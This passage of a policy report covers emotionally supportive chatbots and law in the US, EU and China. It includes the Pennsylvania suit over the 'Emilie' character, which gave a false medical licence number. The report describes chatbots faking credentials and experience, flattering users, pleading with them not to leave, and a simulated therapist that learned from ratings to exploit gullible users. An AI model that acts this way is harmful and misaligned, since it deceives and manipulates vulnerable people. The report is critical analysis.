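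Cheng and colleagues' other experiments are relevant to two remedies. In one, participants read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is compatible with the finding that warmth is risky, because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone and held the advice constant, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the advice change along with the tone. Together, the studies suggest that a sympathetic manner does harm mainly by changing what the model says. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound less sympathetic would therefore not be enough to stop it being sycophantic.

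In the other experiment, the researchers told people that a reply came from either a human or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much as the supposed human's.

The experiments compared chatbots that endorsed people with chatbots that disapproved of them. There was no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The difference between the groups could come partly from criticism making people humbler. The "dependence" in the title is based on how likely people said, after one session, they were to come back. This is much weaker than emotional reliance, which would take months to observe.

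Both of these 2026 papers tested models from the time of GPT-4o, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to models in use at the end of 2026. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, so newer models may well do better on average. But the simulated therapist also did well on average, even though it had learned to exploit users.

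## United States law on chatbots that pose as clinicians

American lawmakers and regulators have mostly targeted conduct that is easier to prove than emotional manipulation, such as a chatbot claiming to be a licensed clinician or a company offering therapy by machine. A regulator can prove that a licence number is invalid without showing how it affected the user. But a law against false credentials would not have covered the simulated therapist that learned to exploit its patients, because it didn't need a licence number to do so.

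### Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, over a character called Emilie. Governor Josh Shapiro announced the suit four days later. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, created a character of his own to talk through, and searched the site for "psychiatry". He picked Emilie from a large number of results. Its profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

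The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration as a psychiatrist in Britain. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, Emilie said yes, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a medical licence number that is not valid in the state.

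Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the suit relies on the decades-old Medical Practice Act, not on any law about AI. The Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practise medicine or to "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, whether by using a title or otherwise. The state does not have to show that anyone was harmed. In its petition, it seeks an order to stop, with no damages or fine. The Shapiro Administration says it also wants a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues.

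This simplifies the case in one respect, because Pennsylvania needn't prove that Emilie gave bad advice or that anybody followed it. It must still show that the company did the "holding forth", even though users create the characters and a character is not a legal person. The petition argues that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character that presents itself as a doctor talk to the public. The company might answer with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. That argument would work better for the profile, if a user wrote it, than for the licence number, which the company's own model produced. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) treats the company's responsibility for characters that users create as a significant open question.

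No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, so Pennsylvania's allegations remain allegations.

### Whether a fiction label is a defence

Character Technologies has answered the suit with its usual defence, that its characters are fictional and every chat includes a notice of this. According to the law firm Dechert, the legal argument is that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

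That would be a serious defense against a patient who sued for damages because a character had misled her, since she would normally have to show that she relied on what it said. It is a weaker defense against Pennsylvania, because the Medical Practice Act prohibits presenting oneself in a certain way, and the sections the state quotes do not require that a patient believed it.

A stronger version of the company's defence is that a disclaimer changes what a statement means. An actor who plays a surgeon on television uses the title, and nobody thinks he is holding himself out as a doctor. On this view, Emilie's claim to have a licence is also fiction. The investigator's method helps the company, because he was talking through a character he had created and so could have looked like someone who had come to role-play.

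A chatbot differs from a television surgeon when a patient asks about its licence. The surgeon can't tell a particular viewer that he can assess her for medication, or give her a licence number for the state she lives in. The site's disclaimer is the same for every character, while Emilie made specific claims in answer to the investigator's questions. A user with real symptoms has no obvious way to show that she has stopped role-playing and wants a true answer.

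Where the disclaimer appears also matters. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, with a notice in smaller type that everything it says is fiction. Hengesbach and Winters found that the notice that a therapist character is not a licensed professional disappears once the user starts writing. Alston & Bird expects regulators to look for disclaimers that are weak, buried or contradicted by what the chatbot does, and thinks the company may struggle to sustain its defence against claims as specific as Emilie's.

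A court could still side with the company, particularly if it decides that reasonable users understand the whole site as a game. But the company would have a much stronger case if Emilie had broken character for one sentence to say it was fictional and had no licence.

### What the state statutes forbid

Pennsylvania had to apply a law written for human impostors to a chatbot. Other states have passed laws specifically on chatbots, which differ considerably in what they prohibit. The table compares five passed in 2025.

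| Law | Main rule | Penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | No stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output | Those in existing licensing law | Licensing boards and other state agencies |
| Illinois HB 1806 | No offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation | The state's professional regulator |
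| Nevada AB 406 | No claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, and no supplying one specifically programmed to do so | Up to $15,000 per violation | The state |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a crisis protocol, and a notice that they are AI if users might otherwise be misled | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Anyone the violation injures |
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots need a crisis protocol and regular notices that they are not human | Up to $15,000 a day | The attorney general |

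AB 489 comes closest to describing what Emilie did. According to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, it applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system, so a company would find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible for the character. It also covers implied claims to hold a licence, which could include a claim to have treated patients for twenty years.

More than three months after AB 489 took effect, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis written for an April hearing, said that platforms were still deploying chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

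Illinois law goes further than AB 489 and forbids some chatbots even if they are honestly advertised. A company that advertised "an AI therapist, not a human, with no licence" would comply with AB 489 but break the Illinois law. Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it have therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

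Nevada's rule against supplying such systems is narrower than the word "ban" suggests. It applies only to systems specifically programmed to provide mental health care. A general chatbot that discusses a user's divorce is probably not covered, as long as its maker doesn't promote it for mental health care. General chatbots are the most common source of emotional support from AI, so this use probably remains legal in Nevada.

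California's SB 243 and the New York law allow people to form relationships with chatbots but try to make those relationships safer. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, given at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires such a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. Companies covered by SB 243 must also begin annual reports on their crisis referrals in July 2027.

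Emilie could claim a medical licence and still comply with both companion laws, provided that the notices telling users they are talking to a machine appeared and the crisis procedure worked. Neither law requires a chatbot to describe its qualifications truthfully or bars it from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

SB 243 is the only one of the five laws in the table that lets users sue. Under its text, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, a person injured by a company's violation of the law can bring a civil action without waiting for an attorney general or a licensing board to act. In September 2026, California added SB 1119, which covers minors who use companion chatbots. It requires independent child safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy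 Regulation* (2026).

### California's vetoed bill and New York's unfinished one

SB 903 would have filled the gap between California's two earlier laws. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), it would have forbidden anyone to advertise or claim to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by claiming that the chatbot was a therapist. This would have settled whether a character that calls itself a therapist without mentioning a licence implies that it has one, which AB 489 leaves open.

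The bill would also have regulated how human therapists use AI. GovBuddy's *SB 903* reports that it would have barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or detecting a patient's emotions unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. Therapists would have needed a patient's specific consent for some uses of AI, and a general agreement to terms of use would not have counted. In a statement from his office, the sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, said that AI could be a tool for professionals "but it cannot be the professional itself".

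LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes on the bill of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Its two-year session ended in November, so the bill would have to be reintroduced to become law.

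According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results, and he invited further work on the subject. In that account, he did not single out the rule against chatbots posing as therapists. A narrower bill with only that rule might have become law.

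Newsom did sign AB 1979 the same day. It bars AI from independently performing tasks that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, and it brings health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. The confidentiality provision could matter to people who tell a chatbot their secrets because it promised to keep them. But it would help users of role-play sites only if a therapist character counts as a health care chatbot, and Character.AI would presumably say that such a character is entertainment.

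New York's bill S7263A, which concerns chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, provides that operators "shall not waive or disclaim liability" by telling consumers that they are interacting with a non-human system. Dechert reports that the state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026, after removing a provision that would have let individuals sue. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day.

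The bill then went to the Assembly, where it was still waiting in June. If the Assembly does not pass it before the end of 2026, it lapses with New York's two-year session. Even if it passes, the clause may not cover every kind of notice. It deals with notices that the speaker is not human, so a company could still try to rely on a different and more useful one, such as a notice that the character has no licence and that any licence number it gives is invented.

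### Federal action

The federal government has mostly asked questions. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. This kind of order is a way to gather information and is not an accusation of lawbreaking. The Commission asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, develop and approve characters, and make money from engagement. The answers could show whether any company designed its characters to keep users from leaving, which outside researchers have been unable to establish.

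In March 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would bar companies from implying that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting and several other professions. According to Alston & Bird, both the Commission and affected individuals could enforce it. The bill would be a national version of AB 489 with a right to sue added, but it has only been introduced and may not pass.

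The Food and Drug Administration can require evidence that a medical device is safe and effective before anyone sells it. Its advisory committee on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised. The agency's powers depend heavily on what a maker says a product is for. Software sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but software sold for wellness or entertainment is usually not reviewed. A role-play site with a character called "Therapist" may therefore need no approval, even though the developer of a careful therapy chatbot faces a long approval process.

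The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026, as Newsom was considering that year's bills, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

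An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override it or a court could strike it down. Depending on how Congress worded a ban on state AI laws, Pennsylvania's suit might survive it, because the Medical Practice Act is a general law that applies to anyone who claims to be a doctor.

### The wrongful-death suits

Several families have sued Character Technologies after a child's death. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. In her complaint, Garcia said that characters had presented themselves to him as a licensed psychotherapist and as an adult lover. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, say that she told a chatbot 55 times that she was having suicidal thoughts and that it never directed her to a crisis line, according to Deseret News. At least six other families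 have sued the company, its founders and Google.

These are the most serious harms alleged against such chatbots, but the suits have not established what caused the deaths. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements may have spared the families a painful trial, but they also meant that no jury weighed the evidence, including the companies' internal records, or decided whether a chatbot's words had contributed to a child's death.

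The suits had effects even without a verdict. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats while the cases were pending, and California and New York now require crisis protocols that address the failure Juliana's parents describe. The suits have done less about false credentials, which were only a small part of Garcia's claims.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The judge in the Florida case also declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, leaving the question open. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from a group that campaigns for free expression, warned that without such protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. A state might, for example, try to ban chatbots from discussing abortion.

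Character Technologies made a similar argument when it asked the court to dismiss the case. As AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains, the company relied on many past decisions rejecting negligence claims against media companies over harmful speech. It also argued that its users have a right to receive the characters' messages, which doesn't depend on the language model itself having rights.

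Garcia replied that output is speech only if a human meant to express something by it. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the two sides argued over an earlier case about Blackie, a talking cat. The judges in that case saw no need for the owners to assert the cat's rights because Blackie could "speak for himself". The comparison partly fits Emilie, since nobody at Character Technologies composed the chatbot's licence number or knew that it existed. But people designed the system that produced the number, and others wanted to read its output.

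Whether chatbot output counts as speech may matter less for false credentials than for anything else a chatbot says. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that calling something speech doesn't automatically protect it. For well over a century, states have punished people who falsely claim to be doctors, and these laws have coexisted with free expression. A court could accept nearly all of FIRE's arguments and still order Character.AI to stop its characters from giving out licence numbers.

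Laws against offering therapy by AI are more open to legal challenge because they restrict true and helpful statements as well as false ones. Illinois defines therapy as services meant to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. A broad reading could cover a chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise, even though a magazine may print the same suggestion without a licence. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, but the limits of self-help are hard to define when the material is interactive.

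### Access to care and enforcement

Some people who can't find a therapist object to the same laws. A company that offered something like Therabot directly to the public would break the Illinois law, even though Therabot reduced symptoms in a trial. ChatGPT, which nobody sells as therapy, would remain available to the same patients. So the ban could leave people using untested products in place of tested ones.

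Defenders of the ban can reply that even Therabot's developers don't think it is ready to work without staff. That justifies a ban for now, but not a permanent one with no exception for a chatbot that later trials show to be safe. A rule like AB 489's does much less harm, because a depressed person loses nothing useful when a chatbot stops falsely claiming to be licensed.

All of these laws are hard to enforce. A month after Pennsylvania sued, reporters from Spotlight PA checked ten popular companion and role-play chatbots. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites other than Character.AI (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter wrote a description that would produce a doctor, so the results don't show what an ordinary user would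 come across. Even so, an order against Character.AI would leave plenty of other chatbots that can pose as doctors.

Chats are also private, so a regulator usually has to pose as a patient or wait for complaints. Pennsylvania has set up a 12-member task force and an online form for reporting chatbots, but most people who believe a false credential won't use the form because they don't know there is anything to report. Licensing boards can't use their usual threat of revoking a licence, because chatbots don't have one.

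The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. If Emilie counted as a single violation in Illinois, the maximum would be $10,000, a negligible amount for a company with 20 million monthly users. If each of the 45,500 interactions counted separately, it would be $455 million. A reasonable court would probably choose something in between, but a company deciding whether to retrain its model would want a more precise figure.

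States can also sue under consumer protection laws, which cover deception in general and so don't depend on a chatbot using a protected title. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies under its consumer protection law, claiming that the company exposed minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

### The gap for false claims of experience

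None of the five laws in the table clearly forbids a chatbot from saying that it survived abuse. AB 489 concerns professional licences, and claiming to be a survivor doesn't imply having one. SB 243 and the New York law require notices that the speaker is a machine, but Meta's assistant carried such a label when it claimed to have a disabled child. The Nevada law covers claims to provide professional care, and a character that only says "I've been through this too" doesn't make that claim.

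The Illinois law comes closest to addressing chatbots that pose as survivors, though only through an exemption for peer support. It defines peer support as help from individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from addiction. A chatbot has no lived experience and isn't an individual, so it shouldn't qualify. But a chatbot outside the exemption is unlawful only if what it offers counts as therapy, and the operator of a character that swaps stories about grief could argue that it doesn't.

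Older laws leave the same gap. California has restricted undisclosed bots since 2019, but only when someone uses them to sell things or influence a vote, so its law would not have covered the University of Zurich's fake survivors. A Federal Trade Commission rule bans testimonials from people who don't exist, which would probably cover a company whose chatbot claimed that a premium subscription had cured its panic attacks. The rule was not written for Therapist 3, which wasn't selling anything when it told a patient that it too had been "stuck" on a medication its doctors called right.

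General consumer protection law might apply to that conversation. A regulator would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable users about something that mattered to their decisions. The company would answer that reasonable users know a machine has never taken antidepressants. That argument has some merit, but a person can know this and still be moved by the story, so a test that looks only for false beliefs can miss emotional manipulation.

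The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, where Hengesbach works, proposes banning such claims. The constitutional objection is stronger for these claims than for false claims to hold a licence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized one false claim of experience, lying about having received military medals. The justices left room for laws against fraud and other lies that cause specific harm. A ban limited to chatbots offered for emotional support, or to users seeking health advice, would therefore be easier to defend than one covering every online character. It would also have to allow fiction, since a user who asks for a story told by a war veteran is not deceived by it.

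Such a ban would be easier to enforce than the rules on credentials in at least one way. Pennsylvania had to check the state's records to prove that Emilie's licence number was false, but no one needs to check records to know that a chatbot has not lost a child.

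## European and Chinese rules on emotional manipulation

The European Union and China both prohibit some emotional manipulation by AI, whatever the chatbot claims to be. The EU's AI Act bans it only where it is likely to cause serious harm, so European regulators have more to prove than Chinese ones. China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also ban encouraging dependence and require companies to respond when they see users becoming dependent, so companies there have to know more about their users' feelings.

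### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the Act bans certain AI practices outright, two of which concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

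Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. That month, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, but they are the best available indication of how authorities will read the Act.

Suppose a man who separated from his wife in spring talks every evening to a therapy chatbot. It agrees that his friends don't understand him, and it says it missed him. By autumn, he has stopped seeing those friends and cancelled his sessions with a human counsellor. The chatbot learned to behave this way from users' ratings, and nobody at the company wanted this outcome.

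### Whether the therapy chatbot breaks the law

Saying that it intended no manipulation wouldn't help the company much. The guidelines expressly cover manipulation that a system learns without anyone intending it, either from manipulative examples in its training data or by gaming human feedback. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist learned in the second way, and the guidelines cite an earlier paper by Micah Carroll, who also worked on that experiment. The Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings and never tested how it treats trusting users would struggle to qualify.

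A false credential or a false claim of experience could count as a deceptive technique. The Commission is lenient about false statements that a model makes by accident, but less so when a company offers the model for use in a sensitive field such as health. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it can apply to an open plea to stay even if the man is aware of its influence.

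Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act probably doesn't protect a lonely user. The Commission's guidelines say that loneliness, which anyone may experience, is not a specific social or economic situation. Long-term mental impairment counts as a disability, so the ban might cover a user with chronic depression. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Gullible people, whom the therapist chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study exploited, are not on the Act's list, so a regulator would normally have to use Article 5(1)(a) to protect them.

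Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the chatbot appreciably impaired the man's ability to make an informed decision and so led him to one he would not otherwise have made. Becoming attached to the chatbot would not meet this test without a decision such as cancelling counselling. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system reaches, but they may consider the particular person instead when the manipulation is personalised. That would make a breach easier to establish here, because many people would merely be irritated by a chatbot that says it missed them.

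Significant harm is the hardest element to establish. The Commission counts psychological harm, and one of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. But it says a human-like companion is unlikely to cause significant harm if it only makes users more engaged, without unhealthy attachment.

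The man's case falls between these examples. If he became severely depressed, and other users had declined in the same way, a regulator would have a good case. If he were only lonelier and somewhat poorer, it probably wouldn't. The farewell tactics of companion apps, which kept people chatting for about another minute in an experiment, would almost certainly not meet the threshold of significant harm. European consumer law has no such threshold, so it may work better against them.

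### Manipulation for the user's own good

The Commission allows therapists to use techniques that would otherwise look suspect, including subliminal ones that patients don't consciously notice, in psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards. Those standards include explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

In another of the Commission's examples, which doesn't mention consent, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards giving up smoking. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5 because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

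By the same reasoning, Article 5 would permit a chatbot to pretend it had been through a divorce to persuade a woman to keep her appointment with a counsellor. A regulator who objected would have to rely on another law.

### The duty to say that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged, as the law firm COBALT notes.

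The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July. According to the compliance company TrustArc, they call for special consideration for children and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A companion app for elderly people might therefore need a notice even if most adults would find it unnecessary.

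This duty is modest because the Act requires the notice only once, by the first interaction at the latest. The company behind Emilie, the character in Pennsylvania's suit, could comply by having the character announce at the start that it was an AI. The company would still break Article 5(1)(a) if the character's false claims were likely to do significant harm.

### The "mirrors" critique

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that neither article will prevent the slow harm that a therapy chatbot can do. People like those who mirror their emotions, and chatbots do this well. A name, a face and a personality further increase the user's trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. If the user is in despair, the chatbot may reflect that despair back and deepen it over weeks or years. No single conversation seems significant, so a law concerned with significant harm may never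 apply. Krook also doubts that AI labels help, citing evidence that they may even increase users' trust.

Krook's main example is a Belgian man whose widow blamed his suicide in 2023 on a chatbot. He had talked to it for six weeks about his fears for the environment, and it reportedly reinforced them "systematically". Krook calls this an "almost textbook" case of manipulation. The case illustrates the mechanism, but the man was already in despair when he turned to the chatbot, and his widow's account can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

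The best reply to Krook is that the Act already covers harms that accumulate, as Krook concedes. The Commission goes further in its guidelines, saying that psychological harm may build up unnoticed and that authorities need not wait for it to appear in cases of "addiction-like" behaviour. It also accepts that a chatbot can manipulate people despite a notice that it is an AI, in which case Article 5(1)(a) may still apply. The Act is also broader than Krook's own account of manipulation, which requires an intent to change the victim's decision.

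That reply addresses the criticism of the Act's wording but not the problem of proof. In the case of the separated man, the company would blame the separation. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could neither foresee nor control, and gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life.

Evidence from many users would be more convincing. If a company randomly gave some users a chatbot that mirrored their moods more closely, and those users fared worse than the others, their separations and redundancies couldn't explain the difference. The Commission expects companies to keep checking that their systems comply with the Act, but doesn't specifically require them to measure dependence over months. Without such data, authorities will mostly learn of slow harm from complaints, and a man who thinks the chatbot is his only friend is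 unlikely to complain. So Krook is probably right that the Act will miss much of this harm, although its wording covers it.

### China's measures on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in December 2025, titled *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025). It issued the final Interim Measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translates them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

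The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of talking and that offer continuous emotional interaction. The word "continuous", which was not in the draft's definition, presumably excludes a general assistant that consoles someone once. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt unless they provide continuous emotional interaction.

Article 8 contains two broad bans. Companies may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 adds that a company may not aim to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. The separated man's case fits the ban on pandering quite closely, and a Chinese regulator would not also have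 to show that he was likely to suffer significant harm.

Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind users to watch the time. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

The rule on leaving may apply to the farewell tactics. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking, or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If "I think I'll log off now" counts as such a request, replying "You're leaving already?" breaks the rule. The text doesn't list the keywords, so companies may argue that a casual goodbye isn't one.

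The final version differs most from the draft in its crisis rules. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final Measures drop this requirement. If a user shows extreme swings of emotion, the chatbot must try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly at risk of suicide or is facing a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

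### The privacy cost of watching for distress

The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text omits this requirement, but companies still can't warn users who seem dependent, or contact a user's family member, without looking for signs in what users write.

The change in the crisis rule also creates a privacy problem. The draft required emergency contacts only for minors and the elderly, according to Singer and Sheehan, but the final version requires companies to ask users in general for a guardian or emergency contact. Daum's objection also applies to a telephone call. For example, a woman may have named her husband as her contact years before she began writing to a chatbot about his violence.

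False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose an app has a million users, 1,000 of whom go through a crisis in a given month, and its software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people in crisis and 9,990 who were not, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. The Measures reduce this problem by requiring clear signs of danger, but a stricter detector would miss more people who hint at suicide without saying so.

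Companies must protect users' chats, let users delete them, and share them only with consent or where a law provides for it. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, whereas the draft would have required consent to train on any chats. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that regulators would soften this requirement, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' chats. A user's messages to a companion about her depression presumably still count as sensitive. But these rules limit what the company does with her messages after it scans them for distress, not the scanning itself. The company must also keep logs and stop its chatbot from producing politically forbidden content, so a user has reason to wonder what else it scans for.

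How widely this monitoring applies depends on what counts as emotional interaction. During drafting, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed that a system should qualify if it meets any two of three criteria: it recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, a company with a warm chatbot could stay outside the rules by not using emotion recognition, and would then have no duty under the Measures to notice when a user was in danger.

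Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final Measures identify vulnerable groups too crudely and should also take users' mental state into account. This makes sense, since a severely depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a healthy pensioner, but it would require companies to find out which users are severely depressed.

The AI Act doesn't specifically require companies to monitor individual users' feelings. It does require them to tell people when they use emotion recognition, but it defines that as inferring feelings from biometric data such as a voice or face, which excludes typed messages. European data protection law also restricts the use of information about health. These rules let Europeans keep more of their privacy, but they also make it harder to detect harm that develops slowly.

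Some of China's rules avoid this trade-off. A company only has to track time to give the two-hour reminder, and it can obey the rule on leaving if its software recognises a goodbye. European lawmakers could copy both rules without requiring anyone to judge a user's state of mind.

### How the two laws compare

| | EU AI Act | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What a regulator must show | A manipulative technique or exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | For the broad bans, dependence or manipulation and its effects; for the specific duties, only a breach such as a missing reminder |
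| Who must act | Companies that develop the system or use it professionally | The company providing the service; app stores must check its filings |
| Monitoring of feelings | No specific duty | Must identify users at risk and respond to distress and signs of dependence |
| Notice that it is an AI | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Always, and again if the user seems dependent |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 200,000 yuan, if no other law sets the penalty |

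EU rules are fairly clear about who is responsible for characters that users create. Someone who writes a therapist character as a hobby is exempt from the duties of a professional user, but the platform remains responsible for its own system. 董 and 汪 think the Chinese Measures are less clear about whom they regulate.

The highest Chinese fine is about $30,000, which is trivial for a large technology company. Regulators can act more effectively by suspending a service, and app stores can refuse to list it. Companies must also file a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an August 2026 legal analysis in Just Security, notes that this assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, although preventing dependence is one of the Measures' main aims.

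### Enforcement by December 2026

European enforcement of both articles formally began only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. By early December, no Article 5 fine for emotional manipulation by a chatbot had been reported. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, but for breaking data protection law.

No fine under China's Measures had been reported either, but companies had already reacted. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-made personas on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, did the same around 15 July, after about ten days' notice. The Measures do not ban such personas for adults, but the companies seem to have decided that removing them was safer than working out which ones encouraged dependence.

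A law against emotional dependence led companies to cut off the people who depended on their chatbots most, giving them little time to prepare. Users mourned on the social platform Rednote for companions they had talked to for years, including some that imitated dead relatives. Some parents were relieved. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed Doubao users to a companion app it also owns, Maoxiang, and many smaller companion apps stayed open.

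## Safeguards in the design and testing of chatbots

Doubao and Qwen closed their user-made personas in July 2026, which removed harmless characters along with any that encouraged dependence. Other safeguards would keep the characters but change how they behave. In *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*, the neuroscientist Ben-Zion (2025) asked companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI, detect distress, set limits on intimacy, and have outside experts audit their systems. Four months later, the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) made similar recommendations and added others, such as limiting what a chatbot remembers.

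Researchers have tried few of these safeguards on real users, and some could hurt the lonely and distressed people who most need protection.

### Reminders that the speaker is an AI

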